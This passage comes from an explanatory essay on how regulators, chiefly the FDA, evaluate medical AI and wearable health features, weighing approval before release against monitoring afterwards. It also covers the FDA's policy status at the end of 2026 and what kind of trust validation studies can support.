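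Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should derive the requirements behind their pass marks, which should arguably come first. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Even an incomplete test is worth running because it can reveal a problem, although passing it would not establish safety. Thirty scenarios could never show that ChatGPT Health was safe, but they were enough to reveal a problem with asthma.

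Developers can also make the system less open-ended. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. Researchers can test that protocol with conventional methods. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Perhaps the agency does not count UpDoc's product because the language model doesn't make the decisions.

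### The case for approval before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments should oversee large general-purpose models somewhat as the FDA oversees high-risk medical devices. Developers would have to prove safety at set points before and after release, and regulators would have direct access to the evidence.

Companies produce evidence when sales depend on it. Apple had to run a clinical study before it could offer hypertension alerts, while OpenAI released its health feature without a comparable one. Oximeter manufacturers mentioned skin colour more often in their public summaries after the FDA issued its 2013 guidance. Apple voluntarily tested its blood oxygen feature, but it chose a flattering headline figure.

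Lunde's review suggests that FDA clearance is a weaker guarantee than this argument assumes. Of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025, Lunde could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still have been tested, because a company can submit a study to the FDA without registering or publishing it, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

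Most of these devices reached the market by showing equivalence to an earlier one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is based on the stricter review that the FDA applies to high-risk devices, so Lunde's figures are weak evidence of how well it would work. The history of the oximeter is a more serious objection. Approval is only as reliable as the test behind it, and it gave hospitals confidence in some oximeters that gave misleading readings for dark-skinned patients.

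Regulators may also struggle to keep up with model updates. The FDA's revised oximeter rules were still a draft almost two years after it proposed them, whereas OpenAI replaced the models behind its health feature within about six months. A regulator that required a new clinical study for every version would either delay improvements or approve models that were already out of date. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members include companies that would bear the cost, but the concern is reasonable. Regulators and developers could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which updates need only a repeat of the original test, as the FDA and Apple did for the hypertension notification.

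### The case for monitoring after release

If tests before release can't cover everything, regulators could accept less evidence at that stage and require more afterwards. The FDA is considering this trade for generative devices. Innolitics argues strongly for it, saying that a study before release covers one version and one group of people, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it argues, can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues as patients and software change. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. But Epic's first sepsis model supports part of its argument, because hospitals learned how badly the model worked only by measuring it in their own patients.

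However, monitoring complaints and usage data can't replace reference tests for finding missed cases. A wearer who gets a false alert may complain, but someone whose apnea the watch misses usually doesn't know it. At a prevalence of 10%, and with Apple's figures for sensitivity and specificity, about 3.7% of people without an alert would have moderate or severe apnea. Finding 100 of these cases would require reference tests on about 2,700 people who had received no alert.

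The FDA's system for reporting harm isn't designed to find such errors either. The American Hospital Association told the agency that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. When a sepsis alert fails to appear and the patient dies, staff may reasonably attribute the death to sepsis rather than to the missing alert.

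MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and surgeons want manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring models after release, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to do it. Manufacturers oppose universal requirements and prefer to rely on existing quality rules, which already require them to handle complaints and correct faults. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argues that locked models may not need monitoring after release. The sepsis results contradict this, since the first model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals that ran the same software.

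Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. Many health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. Marcus Schabacker, head of the safety organisation ECRI, advises hospitals to decide, before buying an AI device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

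Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more afterward is an old idea. An earlier FDA draft would have let the agency accept more uncertainty before release, depending partly on how feasible it was to collect data later. CSPI, a consumer group, called that a reasonable starting point. Lenz observes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice.

Feasibility seems the right criterion for deciding when to rely on monitoring after release. Monitoring works well for a hospital model when later records show who developed sepsis, but poorly for a home blood pressure alert, because most people who get no alert never take a month of cuff readings. For products like the alert, researchers should measure sensitivity before release, while they can still give everyone the reference test.

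### FDA policy at the end of 2026

The FDA has settled its approach to planned updates but not to most of the other questions.

| Subject | Main document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned model updates | Guidance on change control plans | Final, most recently issued in August 2025 |
| Testing and managing AI devices over their lifetime | Draft guidance, January 2025 | On the priority list to become final by September 2027 |
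| Real-world performance | Request for comments, September 2025 | No specific guidance, but a monitoring project has begun |
| Generative AI | Discussion paper, August 2026 | Draft guidance on the same priority list |

Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The agency first issued final guidance in December 2024, with a new section on version control (RAPS, 2024). The August 2025 version also sets out when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

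The broader lifecycle guidance is a 67-page draft (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In it, the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative populations and to watch for changes after release (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). One group that commented on the draft objected that it "encourages, but does not require" monitoring, RAPS reported. The document was on the FDA's second-tier list in an earlier year, and Taylor reports that it is now in the top tier.

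In December 2026, the FDA awarded ECRI a contract to track how AI devices perform in real use (PR Newswire, *FDA awards ECRI contract to monitor real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards (Yesil, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026). It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. The project could supply the independent retests that most devices lack. But hospitals that volunteer probably have better data and more staff than those that don't, so the results may be too favourable. Hospital data will also reveal little about watches that people use at home.

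A separate pilot called TEMPO lets selected makers of digital health devices offer them to patients with chronic diseases while collecting and reporting real-world data. The glucose sensor company Dexcom became the first participant in July, according to the FDA (2026), which plans to accept up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care. MedTech Dive reports that participants are exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. TEMPO therefore tests, on a small scale, the exchange that the FDA is considering for generative AI.

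FDA states on its website that its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not propose policy changes or address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Covington points out that the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as medical devices. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT currently fall outside FDA review, so the proposed tests might never apply to the systems that most people consult.

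Models that hospitals build themselves are another unsettled case. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for those developed at academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues the government should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

### What it means to trust a product

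One kind of trust is accepting a limited claim about a stated use. For the hypertension notification, the claim would be roughly that, among undiagnosed adults like Apple's volunteers, the tested version alerts 41% of those whose home readings meet the American definition of hypertension and 8% of those whose readings don't. Researchers can check each part of this claim, but they need to test it again when Apple retrains the model. The claim also doesn't cover people with a pacemaker.

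Confidence in a product can extend beyond what a validation study tested. Someone who has heard that the watch detected a friend's atrial fibrillation may also believe its blood oxygen reading, or take a month without a hypertension alert as good news. The evidence supports neither conclusion. The watch's features use different sensors, models and reference tests, so success with one is little evidence that the others work. Some of Jordana Cohen's patients have mistaken the lack of a hypertension alert for good news.

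A practical drawback of bounded claims is that few people will read them. Most people rely on hospitals, regulators and companies to judge such evidence, which can be reasonable if the institution has earned their trust. A company that publishes unfavourable results, lets outsiders retest its products and withdraws features that fail deserves more confidence than one that publishes only a headline figure. But a wearer can't infer from good conduct how accurate a device is in a group that nobody has tested.

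Companies could state the limits of what has been validated at the point where people make decisions. After a month without a hypertension alert, the phone could display a notice that the feature misses more than half of people with hypertension, and suggest a cuff reading. A chatbot could state whether anyone has tested its current version on the kind of question the user asked. For most questions the answer would be no, and users have no other way to tell, because the chatbot presents a well-tested answer about stroke symptoms and an untested grade for heart health in the same way.
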